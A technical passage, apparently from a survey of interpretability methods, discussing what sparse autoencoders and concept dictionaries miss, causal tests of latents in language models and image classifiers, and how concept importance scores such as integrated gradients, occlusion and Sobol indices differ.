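They then trained SAEs on the same queries and looked for latents that matched individual names. They measured the match with an F1 score, which is high if a latent is active on most prompts with a given name and on few others. With a threshold of 0.5, they often found 216 latents for single names, as many as there were names in the dataset, but never more than 22 for repeated names. They call this feature occlusion.

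A lack of capacity or data is unlikely to be the reason. The largest SAEs had 8,192 latents, while the reference dictionary needed only about 500 vectors. The training set had 100,000 examples, more than the roughly 93,000 possible combinations of names and word order. Makelov and colleagues also varied the strength of the sparsity penalty over two orders of magnitude and trained for up to 6,000 passes through the data. In the same head, the SAEs often used ten or more latents to represent whether the single name came first or second, and most of these latents had no clear meaning.

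To test whether length was responsible, they subtracted a growing fraction of the single-name vectors from the queries and trained new SAEs on the result. As the single-name vectors shrank, the SAEs found more of the repeated names. The repeated-name vectors had not changed, so this is good evidence that the larger concept was keeping the SAEs from finding the smaller one.

The sparsity penalty could cause this. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length m to the activation, at right angles to all the others, and an SAE represents it with a coefficient c. With a penalty of weight β, the concept contributes (m − c)² + βc to the loss, which is lowest at c = m − β/2. If m is less than β/2, the best coefficient is zero, so a small difference in length can determine whether the SAE represents a concept. But the penalty can't be the full explanation, because the cut-off falls as β does, and the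 repeated names stayed hidden across the whole range of penalties.

A simulation also suggests that length is only part of the cause. Makelov and colleagues added pairs of random vectors whose average lengths matched those of the two kinds of name. SAEs trained on these sums readily found the longer vectors. They had more difficulty with the shorter ones, but only under a strict criterion such as an F1 score of 0.9. At lower thresholds the difference shrank and then disappeared. The real queries showed a large difference even at 0.5, so something absent from the simulation must also contribute.

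Even if a repeated name has no latent of its own, several latents that each respond to a group of names could identify it together. The editing experiments by Makelov and colleagues suggest that this did not work well. Altering up to six SAE latents failed to change the repeated name in the queries of this group of heads, while swapping one vector from the reference dictionary for another succeeded. This evidence comes from one task in one small model.

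### How well the size of an error predicts its effect

Feature occlusion concerns particular concepts. A more general question is how well a residual's length predicts the damage it does. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, measured this by adding random vectors to language models' activations and recording the change in cross-entropy loss, which is the negative log of the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next.

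The length of the added vector was only weakly correlated with the change in the loss. For vectors of the same length, the change varied by up to three orders of magnitude depending on their direction.

Part of that range is expected. The gradient is the vector of the loss's slopes with respect to each number in the activation. A random direction is sometimes almost perpendicular to the gradient, and a small disturbance in such a direction has almost no effect on the loss. The range therefore shows that a disturbance's length is a poor predictor of its effect, but not that the worst directions are a thousand times as harmful as a typical one.

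Multiplying the disturbance by the gradient gave a better prediction than its length did, especially in later layers and for small disturbances. Olmo and colleagues used this result to motivate SAEs that take gradients into account. They expected the result to apply to SAE residuals, whose lengths are generally at the lower end of the range they tested.

SAE residuals do not point in random directions, though, so these measurements don't show how harmful they are. A second experiment, by Olmo and colleagues, compared the slope of GPT-2's loss along random directions with its slope along the difference between two real activations. From layer 3 onwards, the slope was significantly steeper along the real differences, even when the random directions had the same covariance as real activations. If differences between activations are combinations of features, as Olmo and colleagues assume, then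 a residual that contains a missing feature would tend to do more damage than random noise of the same length. They also caution that the output may be nearly flat in a small region around each activation, in which case the gradient would reveal little about the effect of larger disturbances.

### Rebuilt activations in an image classifier

Replacing activations with their reconstructions tests how much a network relies on the actual residual, the part of the activations that the reconstructions leave out. Bhusal and colleagues did this with the image classifier ResNet-34, using 25 concepts per class and only images that the network had classified correctly. With CRAFT's reconstructions, accuracy on the class "Train" from the COCO photograph collection fell from 100 to 40 per cent.

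The readout in this experiment averages the activation over image positions and applies one linear layer, so each class score for the original activation equals the score for the rebuilt activation plus a contribution from the residual. For 60 per cent of the images of trains, that contribution changed which class scored highest. This result doesn't show whether CRAFT missed one important feature of trains or made small errors in many. A dictionary of the same size trained using the model's output kept accuracy at 100 per cent, so using only 25 concepts did not make these changes inevitable.

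CRAFT had very low accuracy on the class "Train". For the dog breed "English Springer", both CRAFT and ICE preserved every predicted label, but the KL divergence was high, so the reconstructions had changed the probabilities without changing the most likely class. On a second network, MobileNetV2, CRAFT again had low accuracy on "Train" and also on "Church". ICE did somewhat better but did not preserve all predictions.

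The earlier ImageNet comparison, in which ICE had a lower reconstruction error than CRAFT but a higher KL divergence, is harder to interpret. Bhusal and colleagues define the error for both methods as the squared distance divided by the number of entries in the activation matrix. But ICE works on separate image positions and CRAFT on averages over them, and the researchers do not say whether they scored both methods on the same matrix. The formula also does not adjust for the scale of the activations. Doubling every number in a matrix and its reconstruction would quadruple the error, although the reconstruction would be no worse in relative terms.

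The KL divergence does not have this scale problem, so the comparison is still evidence that ICE's reconstructions changed the ImageNet predictions more than CRAFT's did. It is weaker evidence that ICE also reconstructed the activations more accurately. The fall in accuracy on "Train" does not depend on this comparison.

### What sparse autoencoders leave in the residual

Makelov and colleagues ran a similar replacement test on SAEs and added its reverse. They first passed the reconstructions through GPT-2 Small and measured how well it still distinguished the two names. They then replaced each reconstruction with its average and left the residual in place. If the dictionary contained everything the task needed, this second change should have been as harmful as replacing the entire activation with its average.

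Makelov and colleagues found that SAEs trained on sentences from the task were significantly, but not catastrophically, worse than the reference dictionary. SAEs trained on general web text were notably worse still, even though they had 8,192 latents and the task-trained SAEs had 1,024. Sentences like those in the task make up only a small part of web text, so errors on them add little to the average error that training minimises. This fits the earlier point about rare features, but Makelov and colleagues did not tune the SAEs exhaustively, and better training might narrow the gap.

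Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, traced which latents contributed to particular behaviours of a language model. They treated the residuals as possible causes too, including them alongside the latents so that the two together still added up to the original activations. Removing the residuals from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, severely reduced performance, while removing them from the attention and feed-forward components was less harmful.

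Adding latents to a dictionary may recover some omitted features but leave another part of the residual largely in place, and that part can still affect the output. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the SAE residual and more than 90 per cent of the variation in its length. The unpredictable part seemed to contain fewer features that the SAE had yet to learn, but it still accounted for a proportional share of the increase in the model's loss. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same texts as smaller ones.

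The effect of a residual can also depend on where in the model it occurs. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, developed a way to certify that an SAE preserves a language model's predictions well enough to put a useful limit on the model's expected loss. They replace the activation at one layer with its reconstruction and leave all later layers unchanged. The method uses only a pool of latents that were active on a separate set of texts. It then limits the original model's expected loss by

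R(M) ≤ R(h) + ε + Δη.

Here R(M) is the expected loss of the original model, and R(h) is the expected loss with the SAE inserted and restricted to the pool. ε is the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and the model with the unrestricted SAE. The last term accounts for new texts that need latents from outside the pool, where η is the probability of such a text and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss. Since researchers can only estimate these quantities from a sample, the final certificate adds a margin for sampling error.

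Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal obtained informative certificates for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. They call a certificate informative if it is lower than the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability, which is an easy standard to meet. A certificate is also weak evidence about individual features. Reconstruction can leave the probability of the correct next token unchanged while changing the probabilities of all the others, and an important but rare feature may hardly affect the average loss.

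The separate terms are more useful for locating errors. In Llama-3-8B, certificates were much easier to obtain for later layers than for early and middle ones. The SAEs at later layers rebuilt the activations more accurately, and the layers that followed amplified the remaining errors less. The weaker amplification is expected from the bounds on multi-layer readouts, because an error introduced late passes through fewer layers. But the differences between layers were much smaller in GPT-2 Small, so having fewer remaining layers does not guarantee that an omission will do much less harm. The effect has to be measured for each combination of model and SAE.

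## Concepts in the dictionary that the prediction does not use

A dictionary can also contain concepts that help reconstruct activations but have little effect on the output, such as the grass in photographs of St Bernards. Replacing activations with their reconstructions doesn't expose these concepts, because the output can stay the same with or without them. Researchers have to test the concepts directly, and the result depends on which property they test.

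### Activity, prediction and effect

A concept is active on an input if its code for that input is not zero. It predicts an outcome if its code is correlated with that outcome across many inputs. It has a causal effect if changing its code changes the output. A grass concept could be active in most photographs of St Bernards and help to predict the answer "St Bernard" without having any effect on that answer.

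In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether active latents affected the answers of five language models. Each model answered questions twice, once directly and once after writing out its reasoning. The researchers recorded which SAE latents were active at the answer in both runs, then removed these shared latents from the direct run and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. The similarity between the two runs' latents was a weak predictor of this fall. A large fall was only 8 per cent more likely when similarity was above average than it was overall.

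They also removed equally large random groups of latents that were active only in the direct run, and the probability hardly changed, even when they matched the size of the change to the activation. Many latents can therefore be active when a model answers without affecting the answer much. SAEs trained to preserve the model's output also need fewer latents, which supports this conclusion.

Prediction is weak evidence of use for a similar reason. Activations contain information that later layers ignore, and a classifier trained on the codes can pick up any of it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, therefore treats prediction and causal effect as separate claims that need separate tests. It also explains how to keep a causal test clean. If researchers replace the activation with an edited reconstruction, they change the concept and discard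 the residual at the same time. To change only the concept, they can add the difference between the new and old codes to the original activation:

a′ = a + V(u′ − u).

Even with the residual left in place, the edited activation may be one that the model would never produce. According to the survey, using the result to explain the model's normal computation therefore requires further evidence.

Whether a concept is unused also depends on the output. Grass may have no effect on the score for "St Bernard" but help the same network tell a golf ball from a ping-pong ball. *VisionLogic* (2025) describes something similar in four image classifiers. Its method picks a few features to explain each prediction. Other features were often active but not picked, and some features explained predictions of several classes. An active feature that was not picked may still raise the class score, though, because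 one feature's contribution was often enough to reproduce the prediction.

### Latents that predict wrong answers

Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, asked whether the latents that predict a language model's mistakes also cause them. They used multiple-choice questions, where the model's preference can be expressed as a margin, the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit among the wrong answers. They tested Gemma 3 1B and 4B on eight datasets covering subjects such as common sense, science and medicine. They presented each question in three prompt formats and with its answers in several orders.

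The latents did predict errors. Classifiers that used the codes at the last token of the prompt separated wrong answers from correct ones with an average AUROC of 0.715. AUROC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing would give 0.5.

However, the choice of latents made little difference. The researchers adapted HalluSAE, an earlier method for detecting false statements by language models, and its latents reached 0.775, while randomly chosen active latents reached 0.761. Information about errors seems to be spread over so many latents that being able to predict errors is little evidence about any particular latent.

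A latent might also predict errors only because it tracks the format of the question. If a model does badly whenever the correct answer is labelled D, a latent that detects this label will predict mistakes. Nourbakhsh and colleagues therefore gave each latent four scores:

- Option letter: how much its code depends on the letter of the correct answer, when the question and prompt format stay the same.
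- Prompt format: how much its code depends on the format, when the question and answer order stay the same.
- Answer order: how much its code varies when only the order of the answers changes.
- Topic and text: its strongest association with the question's category, length or wording.

They ranked the latents on each of the four scores and took a latent's highest percentile rank as its artifact risk. A latent failed the screen if this risk was above 0.80, meaning it was in the top fifth on at least one score. This rule is strict, since 59 per cent of all latents (1 − 0.8⁴) would fail in any one setting if the four rankings were independent. But 95.5 per cent of the latents in the adapted HalluSAE classifier failed in every setting where the classifier used them, so the classifier does seem to have favoured latents that track format or topic.

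The screen removes latents whose connection with errors has another plausible explanation. The model may still use a latent that fails the screen. For example, it may use the topic of a question, or even the letter of an option, to choose its answer.

Of 81,304 candidates, 2,205 passed the screen and met other requirements, such as being active often enough and predicting errors in at least two datasets. The researchers took the 300 best predictors and kept 55 whose concept vectors had a strong direct effect on the logits of the competing answers. They then changed one latent's code at a time on new questions, leaving the residual in place. They set the code to zero or to its mean, or raised it by one, two or four standard deviations. The table shows the results for changes at the question and the answer options.

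| | Selected latents | Random active latents |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the change in margin | 0.187 | 0.146 |
| Wrong answers that became correct | 0.189% | 0.058% |
| Correct answers that became wrong | 0.158% | 0.089% |

The differences in the first two rows were larger than sampling variation would explain, but the difference in the third was not. The selected latents therefore had more influence than random ones, but they almost never changed the answer. In 41,280 interventions, 35 wrong answers became correct and 36 correct answers became wrong. The 35 corrections came from only 14 latent-prompt pairs, because each pair went through five interventions.

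Intervening on these latents rarely corrected a mistake, but this is weak evidence that the model doesn't use them. In more than 90 per cent of its mistakes, each model gave the most probable wrong answer a probability of at least 70 per cent. The correct answer could then have at most 30 per cent, so its logit was at least ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, below the wrong answer's. The average intervention changed the gap between the two logits by less than a quarter of that amount.

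The direction of the effects is a bigger obstacle to calling these latents causes of error. Increases and decreases in the margin almost cancelled out, with an average change of +0.002 for interventions at the question and −0.005 at the options. When the prompt format or answer order changed, the selected latents' effects were not detectably more consistent in direction than those of random latents. Strengthening the intervention steadily increased its effect in only 51.8 per cent of cases.

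The advantage over random latents also appeared only at certain positions. At the last token of the prompt, random latents moved the margin more (0.237 against 0.154). After adjustment for the size and context of the interventions, a clear advantage remained only at the answer options.

The HalluSAE latents moved the margin by an average of 1.76 at the last token, but did not correct detectably more answers. A latent can therefore have a large effect on the output without explaining the errors it predicts. The comparison is imperfect because a typical HalluSAE latent was active on 58 per cent of prompts, while a typical selected latent was active on about 0.13 per cent.

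### Removing latents one at a time and together

Deciding what a latent should affect is easier if it is active on only one word. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) subtracted the contribution of each such latent from the activation and measured the change in the logit of its word. For comparison, they removed other latents of similar strength. The full tests covered 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE. In 178 of those layers, removing the single-word latents lowered the logit significantly more than removing the others.

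The effects were often small. Removing a latent for an ordinary noun lowered the logit of that noun by an average of 0.063, and only 13 per cent of these latents changed it by more than 0.1. For numbers and digits, the average fall was 0.522, and 58 per cent of the latents changed the logit by more than 0.1. The effect across a layer can be statistically significant even when many latents in that layer have almost no effect.

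The result also depends on where researchers measure it. In Gemma-2-2B, with SAEs from the GemmaScope collection, removing latents lowered the word's logit by an average of 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter. But removing early latents caused much more disruption in the layers that followed. A test that measured only the word's final logit would make many early latents seem to have almost no effect.

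The effect of removing a latent also depends on the SAE. Cho and colleagues measured the word's rank at the same layer before and after removing its latent. With LlamaScope SAEs, the rank at most doubled for 96 to 98 per cent of latents, presumably because other latents supplied the same information. With GemmaScope SAEs on the two Gemma 2 models, the figure was 62 to 71 per cent. These full-depth tests used LlamaScope only on Llama-based models and GemmaScope only on Gemma models, so the difference could come partly from the models. But in a comparison on the same Gemma models, BatchTopK latents had larger effects on later layers than GemmaScope latents for the same words.

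A null result from removing one latent is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed groups of latents together in one layer of Gemma-2-2B, using four tasks that depend on the prompt, such as copying a word that appeared earlier. Their only criterion for selecting a latent was that it was active on at least 90 per cent of a task's examples and across most prompts.

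In one task, the model had to apply labels that the prompt had just defined. Removing nine latents of a TopK SAE cut its accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while removing nine similarly active latents left it at 93.6 per cent on average. The effect was weaker in the copying task, where removing five latents of a ReLU SAE left accuracy at 95.7 per cent, against 98.3 per cent for the comparison groups. Hoang and colleagues caution that not every latent in a group need be necessary. Even so, latents they chose by activity alone mattered a great deal as a group.

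They also tested whether a latent has the same effect in different contexts by removing it in up to 64 of them and recording the change in every logit. If the latent always favours the same words, these changes point in a similar direction. This happened for only three of 239 latents from the prompt-based tasks, counting each task and SAE separately, and for only 25 of 10,632 latents connected with facts about cities.

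This variation is expected in a task like copying, where a latent that helps the model copy a word should favour "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. The model could therefore still be using the latents in the multiple-choice audit whose directions were unstable. But the instability makes it hard to describe a latent as simply pushing the model towards a wrong answer.

### Latents that describe inputs and latents that affect outputs

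People usually name a latent after the texts on which it is most active. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) tested how well these texts indicate what the latent does to the output. They multiplied each concept vector by the matrix that produces the model's logits to list the 20 tokens that the latent would promote most if it acted on the output directly, and then calculated two scores.

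The input score is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly increased the latent's code. They took the token from the list that the model then ranked highest, and calculated

(1 − r/N)p,

where r is the token's rank, N is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and p is the token's probability. The output score is the increase in this quantity.

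One latent in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. When the researchers increased it strongly, the model repeated "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. When they increased it moderately, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

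These latents fit a wider pattern in a sample of 6,800 from Gemma-2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, they tended to have high output scores and input scores near zero. In the layers between, both scores were low. Few latents scored highly on both.

The difference matters for steering, which means changing a latent's code to influence what the model writes. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing latents only by their statistical association with a behaviour gives suboptimal results. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) found that the latents most selective for a task's variables did not have the largest causal effects.

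Arad and colleagues discarded latents with an output score below 0.01, about 60 per cent of the total. The average number of intended words in each generated text then rose by about 0.4, from between 0.5 and 0.6. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, they report SAE scores two to three times as high as the original ones. Part of that gain came from rerunning the benchmark. In layer 20, the original score was 0.191, and their rerun scored 0.293 without filtering and 0.546 with it. In layer 31, the corresponding scores were 0.140, 0.387 and 0.470.

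A model may use a latent even if the latent's output score is low. The score counts only the latent's own list of words after one short prompt. A latent in an early layer can affect the answer through later layers, and it may change the probabilities of words not on that list.

Whether a latent appears to affect a feature can also depend on the type of intervention. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes latents whose concept vectors point in the opposite direction to a feature. These latents are never active when the feature is present, so removing them has no effect. But setting their codes to a negative value, which the SAE never does, changes the feature strongly, so they still work well for steering.

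### Interpretable latents in random networks

A latent may be easy to interpret because of regularities in the text, even if the model has not learned to use them. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training SAEs on language models with random weights. These models have learned nothing, so none of their latents can be part of a learned computation.

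One study compared trained Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, with several random versions. For each SAE, a separate language model wrote explanations of 100 latents based on texts that activated them. It then used each explanation to judge whether marked words in other texts activated the latent. In many settings, the explanations of latents from random models did about as well as those from trained models. The gap was larger for the smallest models.

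This is probably because a random network still treats the same word similarly each time. One random model had a latent for "trainers" and another for "papers". When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector at the input, the scores fell almost to chance.

The latents from trained and random models differed in other ways. In trained models, latents in later layers were active on a wider range of words, sometimes with a clear common meaning, whereas in random models latents remained tied to one or a few words at every depth. Heap and colleagues' result shows that a high average interpretability score can't establish that the latents belong to a learned computation, but they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained models than from random ones.

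*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, includes a similar comparison between SAEs from trained and random versions of Pythia-1B. SAEs from the trained model were only slightly easier to interpret, but clearly better when a classifier had to recognise concepts from a few latents. SAEs from the random model scored higher on a test of whether removing latents affects one concept and leaves others alone. These differences are hard to interpret because the tests were designed to compare SAEs for the same model, and classifiers work less well on random models to begin with.

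Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided that problem by using a trained language model and randomizing part of the SAE. In one version, they fixed the concept vectors at random directions. In another, they fixed the weights that determine when each latent is active at random values. In a third, they let the concept vectors change during training but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher.

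These restricted SAEs came close to fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on recognising concepts from a few latents (0.69 against 0.72). They did about as well at changing one fact in the model's output while preserving others (0.73 against 0.72). A successful edit shows that the chosen latents can change the output as intended, but it doesn't establish that they are the units the model uses. The third version is also less random than it sounds, because a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a useful direction at right angles to that starting direction. This leaves considerable room for learning.

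## How concepts are scored for importance

Importance scores measure how strongly an output depends on each concept in a dictionary. For an image classifier, they usually measure how g(uVᵀ), the readout's output for the rebuilt activation, depends on each code uᵢ. This is a form of attribution, which divides a function's output among its inputs. Older attribution methods treat an image's pixels as the inputs and produce a heat map of the regions that mattered. In 2023, Fel and colleagues showed that concept scores are attribution methods whose inputs are codes. They matched the two scores then in use, TCAV and Sobol indices, to existing attribution methods and adapted seven others to score concepts.

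The output has to be a single number. For image classifiers it is usually the logit of one class, but this can be misleading. Suppose grass adds 0.4 to the logit for "St Bernard" and 0.6 to the logit for "Bernese mountain dog". Grass then has a positive score for "St Bernard", although it shifts the odds towards the other breed. To explain why a model ranked one class above another, researchers can instead use the difference between the two logits as the output.

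### Slopes and contributions

The simplest score is the gradient,

φᵢ = ∂g(uVᵀ)/∂uᵢ,

which is the rate at which the output changes as the code uᵢ increases. By the chain rule it equals vᵢ · ∇g, the slope of the readout in the direction of the concept vector. One run of the readout and one backward pass, the procedure that computes derivatives in a neural network, give the gradients for all concepts at once.

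TCAV uses this slope to score concepts that people specify with example images. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). They trained a linear classifier to separate the activations of these examples from those of random images, and took the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary as the concept vector. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which the slope of the class score along this vector is positive.

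A second score, gradient times input, multiplies the slope by the code:

φᵢ = uᵢ × ∂g(uVᵀ)/∂uᵢ.

It costs no more to compute, but it measures something different, as a linear readout makes clear. If the logit is w·a + b, then

g(uVᵀ) = b + Σᵢ uᵢ(vᵢ·w).

The gradient for concept i is vᵢ·w, and gradient times input is uᵢ(vᵢ·w), which is exactly the amount the concept adds to the logit. These contributions plus b equal the logit of the rebuilt activation.

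Suppose a dictionary describes a photograph of a St Bernard with four concepts, and let b = 0. The concept vectors are orthonormal, so the squared length of the rebuilt activation is the sum of the squared codes.

| Concept | Code | Gradient | Contribution to the logit | Share of the activation's squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 83% |
| Muzzle | 1.5 | 2 | 3.0 | 12% |
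| Coat | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 5% |
| Snow | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.05% |

Leaving out grass would add 16 to the reconstruction error, about seven times as much as leaving out muzzle would. But grass contributes only 0.4 of the 4.9 logit, while muzzle contributes 3.0.

Snow has the largest gradient and the smallest contribution. The gradient measures how the logit would respond to more snow. If snow's code rose from 0.1 to 1.5, it would contribute 4.5, more than any other concept. This photograph contains almost no snow, so snow explains little of the logit, but ranking concepts by gradient would still put it first.

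TCAV would score all four of these concepts at 100 per cent, so it could not separate them. With a linear readout, a concept's slope is the same for every image, so the concept scores 100 per cent if its slope is positive and 0 if it is negative.

Contributions also depend on the baseline, the code that stands for the absence of a concept. The table uses zero, so its contributions explain the whole logit. With the average code ūᵢ as the baseline instead, the contribution becomes (uᵢ − ūᵢ)(vᵢ·w), which explains why this photograph's logit differs from a typical one. If the average St Bernard photograph has a muzzle code of 1.4, muzzle contributes only 0.2 here instead of 3.0. For principal components, the variance of the average-baseline contribution across images is λᵢ(w·vᵢ)², the product of variance and sensitivity derived earlier.

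### Scores for nonlinear readouts

With a nonlinear readout, the gradient at a single point can be a poor measure of a concept's effect. Suppose two concepts are both signs of a dog, and the readout adds their codes but never exceeds 1, so g = min(u₁ + u₂, 1). For an image with codes (1, 1), the output is 1. A small change to either code leaves the output at 1, so the gradient and gradient times input are zero for both concepts. But removing both concepts would reduce the output to 0.

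Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the slope along a straight path from a baseline code u′ to the actual code u:

φᵢ = (uᵢ − uᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂g((u′ + α(u − u′))Vᵀ)/∂uᵢ dα.

In practice, researchers compute the gradient at m points along the path and average them, which takes m forward and m backward passes. The scores add up to the difference between the output at u and the output at the baseline, because the slopes along the path account for the whole change. In the example, with a baseline of zero, each slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so each concept scores 0.5.

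Occlusion needs no gradients. It removes one concept and measures how far the output falls:

φᵢ = g(uVᵀ) − g(u₍ᵢ₌₀₎Vᵀ),

where u₍ᵢ₌₀₎ is the code with its i-th entry set to zero. This is the same operation as ablation. It takes one run of the readout for each of the k concepts, plus one for the unchanged code. In the example both concepts score zero, because the other one is enough to keep the output at 1.

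CRAFT uses the total Sobol index, which comes from sensitivity analysis, the study of how uncertainty in a model's inputs affects its output. Each code is multiplied by a random number Mᵢ between 0 and 1, so that every concept varies independently between absent and fully present. If Y = g((u ⊙ M)Vᵀ) is the resulting output, where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, the index is

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all the M's except Mᵢ)] / Var(Y).

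The numerator is the average variance that remains in the output when every concept except i is held fixed. To estimate it, researchers can draw N sets of random numbers and run the readout on each, then redraw only Mᵢ in each set and run the readout again. Half the average squared change in the output estimates the numerator. Doing this for all k concepts takes N(k + 1) runs, or 832 for 25 concepts and 32 sets.

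The table compares these scores for the readout above and for one that needs both concepts, g = u₁u₂, again with codes of (1, 1) and a baseline of zero. The two concepts have equal scores in every case.

| Score | Either concept is enough: min(u₁ + u₂, 1) | Both are needed: u₁u₂ | Cost for k concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 1 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
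| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | m forward, m backward |
| Occlusion | 0 | 1 | k + 1 forward |
| Total Sobol index | 0.60 | 0.57 | N(k + 1) forward |

Occlusion gives no credit to either of two concepts that can replace each other, and full credit to each of two concepts that depend on each other. Integrated gradients divides the output of 1 between the concepts in the same way in both cases, so its scores don't show whether either concept is necessary on its own. The Sobol indices add up to more than 1 because the interaction between the concepts counts towards both.

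Fel and colleagues chose Sobol indices for CRAFT because neural network gradients are noisy, and noisier in layers further from the output. Sobol indices also ranked concepts better than TCAV did when the researchers removed or added concepts in order of importance. But Sobol indices are based on variance, which has no sign, so a concept that lowers the class score can get the same index as one that raises it.

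For a linear readout, most of these differences disappear. The slope is constant along the path, so integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives uᵢ(vᵢ·w). Occlusion gives the same result because every term except the i-th cancels. This is why Fel and colleagues could prove that integrated gradients, occlusion and gradient times input all rank concepts optimally on their tests at the next-to-last layer. The Sobol index becomes the squared contribution divided by the sum of all the squared contributions. In the St Bernard example, it is 0.84 for muzzle, 0.13 for coat, 0.015 for grass and 0.008 for snow. The order stays the same, but squaring increases the largest contribution's share of the total.

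Several other methods are variations on these. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the codes many times and averages the gradients. VarGrad takes the variance of those gradients instead, so for a linear readout it gives every concept a score of zero. RISE multiplies the codes by random masks and scores each concept by the average output across the runs in which it was fully present. HSIC measures the statistical dependence between the output and whether each concept was present.

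The computation needed for scoring depends on the layer as well as the method. At the next-to-last layer, each run of the readout is a single matrix multiplication, so even hundreds of runs take little compute. At an early layer, each run involves most of the network. Some methods also need full runs of the network for each image. Posada-Moreno, Müller and colleagues (2023) examined this problem for factory inspection systems in *Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0*. Their earlier method, ECLAD, scored every concept for every class separately, so ten concepts and 1,000 classes would require 10,000 evaluations per image.

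They replaced this with a score that needs only one evaluation per image. It combines all the logits into a single number, the overall size of the differences between them, and measures how concepts relate to that number. Because this number covers all classes, the score can't show which class a concept supports.

Another computationally intensive option is the Shapley value, used by ConceptSHAP, an earlier extraction method. It averages the effect of adding a concept over every order in which the concepts could be added. In both of the two-concept examples, it would be 0.5. The number of possible orders grows so quickly with the number of concepts that ConceptSHAP estimates the average from a random sample.

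### Scores for one input and for a whole class

Scores for a single input are called local, and they can explain an individual mistake that may not show up in a score for the whole class. In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues gave a ResNet50 classifier a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon, and it labelled the photograph "shovel". The two most influential concepts were "dirt" and "ski pants". People clearing snow from a driveway often wear ski pants, so the network had probably matched the astronaut's suit to ski pants.

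Class-wide scores can summarise many inputs with an average, a variance or, as in TCAV, a share of inputs. The order of operations matters when taking averages. Suppose a concept is active on one input in 100, where its code is 10 and its gradient is 1, and its gradient is −0.1 on all the other inputs. Multiplying the average code by the average gradient gives −0.009, which suggests that the concept slightly lowers the output. Averaging the products gives the correct contribution, +0.1.

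The average of the code multiplied by the gradient differs from the average code multiplied by the average gradient, and the difference is the covariance of the code and the gradient. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, found that in language models this covariance was larger than the product of the averages for a substantial share of the latents they tested. Researchers should therefore compute local scores before averaging them.

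Even a correct average can be the same for a concept that matters a little in every image and one that matters greatly in a few. Fel and colleagues therefore used local scores to define two class-wide measures. A concept's prevalence is how often it scores highest among the concepts in an image. Its reliability is the network's accuracy on the images where that concept scores highest.

They applied both measures to the class "lemon", using NMF concepts from the next-to-last layer and integrated gradients. The texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90 per cent of the images. Another concept, a pile of round yellow objects, was much less reliable. When this concept scored highest, the network was right only 40 per cent of the time. The local scores also helped explain why the network wrongly labelled some images "lemon". It apparently mistook an orange for a lemon because of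 its peel, and a cathedral roof because of its wedge shape.

Both measures use only the top concept in each image, so they discard a lot of information. In the St Bernard photograph, they would count only muzzle, although coat supplied a quarter of the logit. A concept that came second in every image would have a prevalence of zero. Reliability can also be calculated from only a few images. Peel texture came first in 90 per cent of the lemon images, which left 10 per cent for the other three concepts. Low reliability also does not prove that a concept caused the errors, since pictures of piled-up fruit may be harder to classify for other reasons.

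### Direct effects in language models

Researchers score the latents of language models in similar ways, but they usually leave the residual in place, as in the ablation tests described earlier, so the scores describe the original model rather than one that runs on reconstructions.

Direct logit attribution is the counterpart of the contribution uᵢ(vᵢ·w). Whatever a latent represents in the residual stream can reach the final layer without further processing. The model then normalises the total and multiplies it by the matrix that produces the logits. The direct contribution of latent i to the logit of token t is

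uᵢ(vᵢ·w_t)/s,

where w_t is the vector for token t in that matrix and s is the factor by which the normalisation divides the activation. This calculation treats s as a constant, although in reality changing the code would also change s slightly. It requires no extra runs of the model.

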